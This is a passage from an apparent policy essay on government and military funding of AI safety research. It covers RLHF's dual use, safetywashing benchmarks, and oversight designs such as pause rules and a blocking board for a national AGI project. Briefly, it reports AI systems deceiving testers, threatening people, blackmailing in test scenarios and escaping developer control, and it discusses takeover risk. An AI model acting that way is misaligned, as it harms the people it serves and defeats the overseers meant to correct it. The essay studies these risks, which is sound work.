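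At the hearing in May, two of the judges had also worried that AI itself is unpredictable. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a sound reason to pay for interpretability research but a strange reason to exclude a single supplier, since rival models are black boxes too. The fear that a company will enforce its own limits applied more specifically to Anthropic, which had openly refused to drop them.

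Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

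### What a developer can still refuse

Anthropic kept its limits and lost the military as a customer. It told the court that canceled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Many smaller companies would give in to a threat like that. Anthropic's refusal also did little to limit the military. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks. If even one of them accepts every lawful use, the Pentagon can do with that company's model what Anthropic would not allow with Claude.

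The June memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to all security agencies. They must make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable, weaken or significantly change a system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law allows. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. These rules plainly cover a remote off switch. They may also cover a model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests, because refusing stops troops from using the system for those tasks.

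The government has a serious argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, said a company should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike Anthropic's executives, elected officials answer to voters. Another company might impose limits that most voters would hate, or switch off a system during a battle.

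But a clause allowing any lawful use protects the public only as well as the law does, and the law often lags behind technology. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC complained that the memorandum merely "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Congress could settle much of the dispute by restricting autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The clause would then include those limits, and no company would have to defend them alone.

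Not all defense funding brings this kind of pressure. A university team with a basic research grant publishes its findings and doesn't run anything that soldiers rely on, so the Pentagon has little to demand from it beyond the research. A company that sells the military a working model is in a much weaker position, because once officers have built their plans around the model, they will see its safety limits as a threat to the mission.

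### The testers move closer to the president

Political control over civilian testing has also tightened. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center was already weak. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director.

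Critics fear that the White House could tone down CAISI's findings to suit the AI industry or the president's plans. For example, testers might find that a new American model gives novices real help with a pathogen, a week after the president praised its maker. Without a permanent director to back them, the testers may find it hard to insist on a blunt report. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, which makes its findings harder to trust than government crash tests of cars, whose results are public.

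Others think being close to the president could bring the center prominence and money, though the money hadn't arrived by early November. A testing office doesn't make anyone safer if nobody in power listens to it, and the Federation of American Scientists wanted the director of its proposed CAISI+ to advise the president directly. But the director would have had a formal role under that plan. Under an informal arrangement, outsiders can't tell who is allowed to change a report.

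Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy as head of the Super Intelligence Force, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Fortune reported. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who oversees DARPA. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

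The group is meant to draw on people outside the military and intelligence agencies. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is a member, and Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Clayton used to run the agency that protects investors. Still, the intelligence agencies he oversees mostly study foreign threats, and the National Security Agency already decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special review.

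### Harms without an enemy

The June executive order on AI, as published in the Federal Register (2026), makes it national policy to harden computer systems against "external threats" and to stop adversaries from stealing American technology. Both are worthwhile, but much of the harm AI does involves no adversary. A program that studied only hostile threats would cover some dangers far better than others:

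| Harm | Who or what causes it | Would the program study it? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers | An attacker | Yes |
| A novice gets help making a pathogen | An attacker | Yes |
| A model escapes its developer's control | The AI system | Perhaps, if officials treat the system as an opponent |
| A power grid fails because of an unreliable model | Nobody intends it | Only if the grid serves the military or an enemy could exploit the flaw |
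| A chatbot worsens a user's mental illness | Nobody intends it | Probably not |
| Police arrest the wrong person after a false face match | Nobody intends it | Probably not |
| An agency tracks peaceful protesters | The government itself | Very unlikely |

Actual policy is somewhat broader. NSPM-11 forbids security agencies to use AI for censorship, "ideological bias" or unlawful surveillance, but it has no specific rule about systems that make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to video of a shoplifter. Researchers had already found that such software often made more errors with Black faces. Much of that work came from universities and from NIST, CAISI's civilian parent, which tested the software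 and published the results.

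## Can safety research end up serving capability instead?

Money for AI safety can make AI more powerful in three ways. A safety technique may also help companies or armies build better products and weapons. Solving a safety problem can remove the main reason for not using a system. And a program that Congress approves as safety research may spend its budget on chips and general AI development. Civilian money can have the same effects, but a military sponsor is more likely than a charity to want the added capability.

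### Techniques with two uses

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognize. People watched about 900 pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each. A model learned to predict their choices, and the robot practiced until the model gave its movements high scores.

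Alignment researchers wanted reinforcement learning from human feedback because nobody can write down everything people want from an AI system. The method also made language models much easier to sell. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, trained with the same method, came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

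People disagree about how much of this success came from RLHF. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, defended his research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the comments, one critic gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT and guessed that the chatbot's release had brought $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought people were more impressed by a free, convenient chat window, and that training on good sample conversations would have worked about as well. He was willing to accept the $10 billion estimate, which was 2 to 5 percent of the critic's estimate of total AI investment. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and his own work by a few days.

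A few weeks would be a small loss for a method that made later systems safer. But these are guesses, one of them by a researcher judging his own work, and they leave out the critic's other worry, that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

Improving reliability also serves both safety and capability. An AI agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 20-step task only 36 percent of the time, if its errors are independent. At 99 percent per step, it will finish 82 percent of the time. Both a safety researcher and the designer of a weapon that must navigate itself to a target would welcome fewer errors. Biodefense had a similar problem, since research on defenses against dangerous pathogens gave more people access to them.

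### Could better alignment make misuse easier?

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider a future AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Such an AI may take control from humanity if its goals differ from its makers', because power helps with almost any goal. But if it does what its makers want, they could use it to dominate everyone else. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores instructions, so research that makes AI obey could make the plan possible.

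Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see the same problem in today's techniques. RLHF trains models to be helpful and honest, which makes them better sources of dangerous information whenever their training to refuse harmful requests fails. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest, and the same method can make it less honest. They conclude that a government that greatly increased funding for alignment would face this tradeoff.

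*Position* (2026) makes a similar argument about current systems, warning that alignment researchers are building a censor's toolkit. Training that stops a chatbot from producing hate speech can also stop it from criticizing a government. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, avoid discussing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

Aligning AI with the interests of everyone it might affect could in principle prevent one group from using it to exploit another, but anyone who controls the model's weights can retrain it to serve narrower interests. Developers could instead aim for partial alignment, enough to prevent a takeover but not enough for people to use the AI in elaborate plots. But partial alignment could also produce an AI that people can direct well enough for one catastrophic attack and that might still turn on them.

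Developers could instead train AI to resist misuse. A very capable system might do this well, but many customers want an assistant that does what it is told. Safety researchers also want to be able to correct an AI that has gone wrong, and anyone who can correct its goals can usually replace them with bad ones.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness. A robust model keeps behaving as its developers intended when users try to trick it, which blocks some misuse without making the model more obedient in general. But if its goals were bad to begin with, robustness could make them harder to fix. The two philosophers also favor outside risk assessments and measures to slow the race, which should reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse.

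The tradeoff is a reason to care about who will control the AI. A program that makes AI follow its operator's orders, but funds no work on which orders it should refuse, adds more to the risk of misuse than one that works on both. The tradeoff is a weak argument for abandoning alignment research, because someone reckless enough to seize power with an obedient AI might well try it with a disobedient one, which would expose everyone to the danger of an AI takeover.

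### Removing a reason to hold back

DARPA openly wants its safety research to increase the use of AI. It expects AI Forge's research to speed up adoption by companies and federal agencies, and it wants universities to help close a "mission-ready AI gap". It also tells AI companies that taking part can "expand national security credibility", which should help them win government customers.

Companies also want safety work to increase the use of their products. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some of its testers and told a reporter that it loved him. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, then allowed longer ones over the following months as its fixes made the chatbot safer.

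When a safety improvement leads people to take on more dangerous work, the added danger can cancel part of the gain. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy invented a lamp that was much less likely than an open flame to ignite gas in coal mines. Mine owners then sent workers into seams that had been too dangerous before. In 1835 an explosion at Wallsend, in northern England, killed 102 men and boys in a seam they could work only with such lamps. Demand for coal was growing anyway, so the lamp does not explain all the later deaths, but the owners had used some of the added safety to dig more coal.

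With AI, this effect should be largest where unreliability is the main reason people don't use it. With better control methods, a bank might let an AI agent move money without human approval. Such methods would matter less where a law forbids the use or the system costs too much.

### How capability research can pass for safety

A bigger budget for AI safety gives researchers a reason to describe their work as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They attribute the practice to researchers who want grants, companies that want to look responsible, and a habit of assuming that whatever a well-known safety team publishes must be about safety.

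Their study, led by Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics and reasoning, and combined the results into one capability score. That score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results on those tests. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety benchmark. In the table below, 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means exactly opposite rankings.

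| Benchmark | What a high score should show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | It answers expert science questions, for research on supervising advanced AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people of different groups alike | 0.33 |
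| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability, so a company could raise them simply by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

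The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two standard ways and found that one measure had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and the other only 0.20. A grant applicant who used the first to compare models could report better calibration when the models had only become more accurate.

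The study can't show whether any particular safety technique works. The richest companies may do the most safety training and also build the strongest models, which would make the two correlate. A property that improves with capability can still matter for safety, since a truthful model is safer than one that spreads errors. But if ordinary product development will make models more truthful, extra safety money may do more good elsewhere.

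Most of those 26 models are now long out of date. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability, sometimes negatively, than with scores on other tests of the same kind. The clearest exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

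One score from BBQ, a bias test, correlated more with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. Yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Two years earlier, Ren and colleagues had criticized companies for using a closely related BBQ score.

"Safety" may also be too broad a word for what these tests measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight benchmarks across 134 models and found three separate abilities. How strictly a model refused requests barely predicted how truthful it was.

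Results for AI agents conflict:

- *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models make dangerous choices, found almost no relationship between safety and general capability, with a correlation of 0.10.
- *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models generally behaved more safely on long computer tasks, but still made unsafe mistakes.
- Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that models with more academic knowledge were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models.

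Wang and colleagues also showed that a headline score can mean little. On one test of whether models recognize unsafe behavior by agents, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models. A funder can't assume that stronger agents will be safer, or that a higher safety score proves a grant worked.

### The Genesis Mission: where the money went

A safety program can also pay for capability directly. Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety, for example, would include training very large models. The Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program to use AI in science, was not presented as safety research, but it shows how quickly money can move under a national mission and how little may go to safety if nobody asks for safety work.

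President Trump launched the mission in November 2025 without a defined budget. The next month the Energy Department committed its first $320 million, which Çıtak (2025), in *DOE announces $320M for Genesis Mission AI initiative*, described as support for research platforms and faster model development. GovConWire, a news site about government contracting, lists two further steps before the large announcement in July:

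| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than $320 million | AI models, robotics and autonomous laboratories |
| March 2026 | $293 million | A call for proposals in more than 20 areas |
| June 2026 | $1 billion | A partnership with Japan |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments from federal agencies |

These amounts may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Even so, $5 billion within eight months is 500 times CAISI's annual budget.

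None of the Genesis Mission money is publicly marked for AI safety. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges, from childhood cancer to the electric grid, and none is about making AI systems safe. One would use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon parts. Another, on detecting biological threats, might help if someone used AI to make a pathogen, but would not make the AI itself safer. The White House gave no breakdown of the money and presented the challenges as examples, so individual projects may include some safety research.

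The Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). They came from the $293 million call, so they probably account for about 6 percent of the $5 billion. Universities lead 168 of them. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes the largest as a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI in nuclear energy. That project would get twice CAISI's budget each year. The winners will also get access to advanced models and the national laboratories' computers, which alignment researchers also want. The department can still withdraw an award before paying it.

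CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is also running Genesis efforts, two of them through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

Much of the $5 billion pledged for AI in government-backed research was already in science budgets. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Overall federal science funding is set to fall in 2027. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* describes the commitments as one of the clearest signs that the administration is shifting science spending toward AI.

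This could hurt alignment research. NSF helps run AI Forge, and at the same hearing lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. If NSF pays for Genesis projects out of a shrinking budget, it will have less to spend on research into why models deceive people.

### Why useful safety research may still be worth it

Few people will willingly use a safety method that makes AI less useful. Companies adopted RLHF quickly because it improved their products. If it had made chatbots safer but clumsier, a government might have had to require it, and some developers would have resisted. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut precautions because precautions slow them down, so even a reckless team would have no reason to skip a precaution that had no drawbacks.

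Christiano also argued against withholding such methods to slow AI down. He compared withholding them to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. He thought researchers needed to fix the basic problems before they could work productively on the harder ones.

Safer systems can also replace more dangerous ones, and the benefit can be large even if use grows. Airliner accidents killed more than 2,000 people in 1972 and fewer than 100 in 2023, although airlines carried roughly ten times as many passengers in 2023. Regulators also investigated airline crashes and could ground a type of aircraft, while Britain's coal mines had no government safety inspectors until 1850.

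An army that gets a more reliable AI model might also keep using its old, less reliable one. The defense of dual-use research is convincing if the army retires the old model, but much less so if it keeps both.

### A test for a project

Anyone judging a proposal can ask whether it would improve safety more than it would improve the results that an ordinary capability budget already pays for. Ren and colleagues call this "differential safety progress". Measuring it requires comparing equally capable models built with and without the proposed method. Suppose a team reports that its new model deceives testers in 10 of 100 trials, while the old one did so in 20. If an equally capable model built without the team's method does so in 12, the method accounts for only two of the ten fewer deceptions, and general progress accounts for the other eight.

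Here is how the test might come out for some typical projects:

| Project | Benefit to safety | Benefit to capability | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a test for deception that models can't game | Large, if it works | Small | Yes |
| Confine agents that may have bad aims | Large | Moderate, because people could use more agents | Probably |
| Help agents finish longer tasks without errors | Moderate | Large | No |
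| Train a larger model to study its dangers | Uncertain | Large | Only if smaller models can't answer the question |
| Speed up weapons design with AI agents | Little or none | Large | No |

A project can pass this test and still make misuse easier, so who will control the results is a separate question worth asking. Whether a line of research passes can also change over time. RLHF probably passed in 2017, when researchers were using it to train a simulated robot to do backflips and few companies had any use for it. By 2023 every major chatbot developer had a commercial reason to improve it, and a public safety grant for the same work would probably have failed the test.

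## Can a program keep the money and limit the hazards?

Congress could write protections into a defense-funded safety program before spending any money on it. These rules would specify who runs the work, who may read the results, what the money can't be used for, who checks the program, who else takes part and when it ends. Each would reduce at least one of the hazards, but each would also have a drawback, usually added expense, slower work or less access to the best models.

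### Who runs it, and who can read the results

Putting the program in a civilian agency reduces military control of its priorities. The Commerce Department has more reason than the Pentagon to ask how an AI system affects people other than its operator, and a project there would look less threatening to Beijing. Civilian programs usually have smaller budgets, like CAISI's $10 million, but Congress could get around this by giving a civilian department defense money. The Energy Department already receives more than $20 billion a year from the national defense budget for nuclear weapons, naval reactors and cleanup. However, money provided this way may come with the secrecy of weapons work.

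Civilian control doesn't guarantee openness either, since CAISI went quiet in 2026 while still part of the Commerce Department. A legal duty to publish would address secrecy more directly. Whether researchers with defense grants can publish freely now depends on how officials categorize their work. DARPA tells applicants that it doesn't expect to restrict fundamental research, but that the government has "sole discretion" over what counts as fundamental.

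A law could instead require officials to justify secrecy. For example, an agency might have to publish each result within 90 days unless a named official told Congress in writing which passages had to stay secret and why. The Pentagon's inspector general already works under a somewhat similar rule. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the inspector general's findings go to Congress twice a year and become public within 60 days, except for anything that would threaten national security.

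A duty to publish would make some companies less willing to lend researchers their unreleased models. It would also achieve little if officials could withhold whole documents, as they did with all seven pages of the White House's testing framework.

### What the money may not buy

Congress often forbids agencies to spend money on particular purposes. Since 2011, for instance, it has barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with the Chinese government, with few exceptions. A similar ban on using a safety program's funds to train frontier models would keep the program from turning into a capability program and make it less alarming to rivals.

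A limit on computing power would be simpler to enforce than a limit on purpose. The Federation of American Scientists would allow CAISI+ 512 chips, which could test a leading model but would take far too long to train one. Meta used 16,000 chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

Congress would have to revise the limit as chips improve, and a small cluster could still retrain an existing model to do something dangerous. An agency could also use the safety money for tests it had already planned to pay for, then spend the money this freed in its own budget on a large training run. The main drawback of a ban is that the program would depend on AI companies. If a danger appeared only in models that the companies refused to share, the program couldn't build its own model to study it.

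### Reviewers, partners and an end date

Outside reviewers can catch capability work labeled as safety. For CAISI+, the Federation of American Scientists wants the Government Accountability Office to conduct the three-year review and the National Academies to separately study the center's scientific rigor. Auditors can trace the spending, but scientists are needed to judge whether a new method made a model safer than an equally capable one.

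Reviewers' legal powers vary widely. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The Energy Department has to give the board access and answer its recommendations, but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a civilian reactor. Reviewers with more power can cause longer delays. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

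Foreign partners reduce both secrecy and suspicion, since it is hard to hide research from a government that helps pay for it, but they also increase the risk of leaks. Defense money makes some partnerships nearly impossible. DARPA screens researchers for ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and cannot fund a project that includes anyone in a Chinese talent program that the U.S. government considers malign. These rules may stop spies, but they leave little room to work with China, the country that an American safety program most needs to reassure.

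An end date makes it harder for a program to outlive its purpose, as the Manhattan Project did for scientists who had joined to beat Germany. But a doctoral student needs about five years, and a deadline favors quick results. As a partial remedy, DARPA may keep paying a university's doctoral students and recent PhDs for up to two semesters while they look for other work if the university's part in a program ends early. The Federation of American Scientists proposes eventually making CAISI+'s core functions permanent and having Congress periodically renew particular initiatives. This would suit a testing center better than a single deadline for everything, because its staff need years of experience.

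### Britain's civilian institute

Britain's AI Security Institute studies security threats but is part of the civilian science and technology department. Its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers, began in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

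By early 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those teams improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Sixty won grants, averaging about £450,000. Some of the grants fund basic research with no military mission. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a team at Stanford is trying to make the outcome of training more predictable.

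Government partners in Canada and Australia support the project, along with charities and companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The project therefore avoids military control but lets AI companies help pay for research that might show their products are unsafe. At its launch, the advisory board included two Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, but also Zico Kolter, who sat on OpenAI's board.

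The project hasn't offered researchers steady support. When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants, it promised another round that summer. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute itself, under the heading "AI Security". That is nearly twice the institute's reported yearly budget, though the Treasury may spread it over several years. The increase came 20 months after the institute added "security" to its name, but it also followed a summer of reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, so the new name can't fully explain it. Still, Britain has shown that a government can pay for AI security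 work without sending the money through its defense ministry.

The institute's biggest weakness is access to models, because it can't legally compel companies to share them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had reversed itself by October 11. The interruption lasted 17 days, which is a long time for a tester who may have only a few weeks with a model before its release.

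*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the institute rely less on early access, support British testing firms, and work on verification. It also warns the institute against becoming a research funder, because that could overstretch its technical staff. The Alignment Project already carries some of this risk, since institute researchers who help applicants plan their projects have less time to test models. A larger program could hire separate staff to run its grants.

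### A joint civilian and military program

A joint program lets civilian agencies help choose projects that defense agencies pay for. AI Forge, DARPA's university program with the National Science Foundation, funds only fundamental research, which should limit secrecy. The military still has the stronger position, however. Of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists, only the National Science Foundation and CAISI are outside the military and intelligence agencies. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign nationals need approval to take part in a team's pitch.

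Congress could strengthen the civilian side of such a program by giving it half the votes and a reserved share of the money for projects no military sponsor wants. The Pentagon might then contribute less, since it would be paying for research it had not chosen.

### A government-run project with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a much riskier arrangement, in which the US government takes control of the development of artificial general intelligence. The paper takes no position on whether this should happen and instead describes how to make it less dangerous. It promises four priorities for the project but names only three:

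- **Assess how hard alignment is.** If deception persisted despite repeated fixes, that would suggest the problem is hard. Fixes that kept working as models grew would be more encouraging.
- **Keep the option of stopping.** The leaders should be ready to give up on building the technology quickly if they learn that they can't do it safely.
- **Plan for the end.** They should decide early how to use a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away other countries' sovereignty and without provoking an attack.

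Seven safety features would put these priorities into practice:

1. **Fast reporting.** Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, the government's system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a review panel without revealing their names.
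2. **Pauses.** Any technical worker could halt a training run, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production line. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order one.
3. **A board with legal authority.** Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the power to block the project's next step. The board would vote before a model's training, after its first stage, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before it received new permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case and win more than a simple majority.
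4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team would check whether the safety rules worked and whether people followed them. Another would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and would have no part in deciding which risks to accept.
5. **A geopolitics division.** Its staff would track China's progress and plan for crises such as stolen model weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup by people inside the project. They would work apart from the developers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.
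6. **A verification project.** Researchers would develop ways to check that countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI, perhaps with controls built into the chips.
7. **A plan for automated research.** The board would limit how much authority AI researchers could have and how far they could speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to check it.

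A spy or saboteur could use the pause rule to disrupt the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour, but accepts some of this risk because a dangerous model might leave no time to find a manager.

The board has a harder job. Nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a project following these rules would probably have to pause. If Congress had approved the project to beat China, each pause would look like a failure, and the president would be under pressure to replace board members who voted to pause. The board is modeled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in June 2025 President Trump fired one of that commission's members, Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause.

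These features would do more to prevent accidents than to calm a race with China, which could see an American government project to build the most capable AI in the world but could not tell whether the board had real power. The paper also leaves most of the danger of concentrated power outside its scope, although it plans for the possibility of a coup. The features are therefore better suited to limiting the damage from a project a government has already decided on than to justifying a new one. Several, including the dissent panel and the separate risk team, would also be useful in a smaller program.

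| | Britain's institute | Joint program | Government-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities | A civilian department, with outside advisers | Civilian and military agencies | The president, with a board that can block steps |
| Openness | Open to partners abroad, but some test details stay private | Mostly open research | Mostly secret |
| Builds frontier models? | No | No | Yes |
| Likely effect on the arms race | Small | Small if the research stays open | Large |
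| Main weakness | It needs companies' permission to test models | Military sponsors have more influence | Leaders may override the brakes |

### Protecting humanity instead of one nation

Advocates could also keep the security argument but make it about protecting all of humanity. A law might define the program's purpose as reducing the chance that anyone, in any country, loses control of advanced AI. If a Chinese company then adopted an American method for detecting deception, officials could count it as a success instead of a leak. They would also find it harder to justify keeping general safety methods secret.

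Verification would fit this purpose especially well. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions, so that each country could check whether the other was complying with a treaty limiting the size of such explosions. Hastings-Woodhouse would likewise keep work on verifying AI agreements outside the secret part of a government project, with lighter security checks, so that foreigners could join. If danger forced the American project to pause, the United States would tell China, ideally with evidence China could check, and try to negotiate a treaty.

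A program that helps a rival loses political support, because members of Congress answer to American voters. Cooperative Threat Reduction, which paid to secure and destroy former Soviet weapons, got around this by presenting help for a rival as protection for Americans. An AI program could make the same case, since a model that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could harm people in Ohio. But DARPA's rules on foreign ties make it poorly suited to running work with Chinese scientists, so the Energy or State Department might have to do it.

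A government that believes it is protecting all of humanity might also feel entitled to take extreme measures, such as bombing a foreign data center or monitoring every large computer in the world. A program meant to protect humanity would therefore need legal limits as much as a national one would.

### A break-even example

A simple calculation can show how much harm would cancel a program's benefits. All the numbers here are illustrations, not estimates. Let *p* be the risk of an AI catastrophe without the program, *r* the relative cut in that risk if all the money reached safety work, and *s* the share that actually does. Let *h* be the relative rise in risk that the program causes through racing and secrecy. The new risk is then

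*p*(1 − *sr*)(1 + *h*)

This is lower than *p* only if *h* is below *sr*/(1 − *sr*).

Suppose the original risk is 10 percent, the program could cut it by a tenth, and half the money reaches safety work. The limit on *h* is then about 5.3 percent. If racing and secrecy add 3 percent to the risk, it falls from 10 percent to about 9.8 percent. If they add 8 percent, it rises to about 10.3 percent. The original risk affects the size of the change but not whether the program helps. The table gives the limit on *h* for other cases:

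| Cut in risk if all the money reaches safety work | 25% reaches it | 50% reaches it | 100% reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 8.1% | 17.6% | 42.9% |

Honest outside review and a budget line reserved for safety work would each raise *s*. Publication and foreign partners should lower *h*, and publication may also raise *r*, because more researchers can find mistakes and build on the results. The quantities are therefore linked, although the formula treats them as independent, and a secret program could do badly on several at once.

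The formula also leaves out what happens to money that doesn't reach safety work. If an agency wastes it on consultants, the only loss is whatever else the money could have funded, but if the agency buys stronger models, the danger may rise further. The benefit may not grow in proportion to spending, since a sensible funder pays for the best projects first. A rival may also react as soon as Congress announces the program, years before the research makes anything safer. And a single figure for catastrophe omits harms such as unlawful surveillance, which could get worse while the risk of extinction fell.

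The formula compares the defense program with doing nothing, but a smaller civilian program might be a better alternative. Suppose one would cut the risk by 2 percent without provoking anyone. If *r* is 10 percent and *s* is 50 percent, the defense program would do better only if *h* stayed below about 3.2 percent, instead of 5.3 percent. This comparison matters most if the defense money would replace the civilian program rather than add to it.

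The least known quantity is *h*. Auditors can estimate the share of money that reaches safety work, and experiments can at least show whether a method makes today's models safer. But nobody can observe how China would have behaved without the program, and Chinese officials may not know themselves. A small, open university program probably adds very little to the race, but its benefit is small too. If it could cut the risk by only 0.1 percent and half the money reached safety work, a 0.05 percent rise in risk from racing would roughly cancel the gain. No one can measure effects that small, so the program has to be judged by what it buys, publishes and forbids.

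### Questions for a new proposal

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks what plan would let a project either build aligned AI or "safely notice that its development strategy is too dangerous". Smaller programs need a version of that question too. Anyone judging a new proposal could ask:

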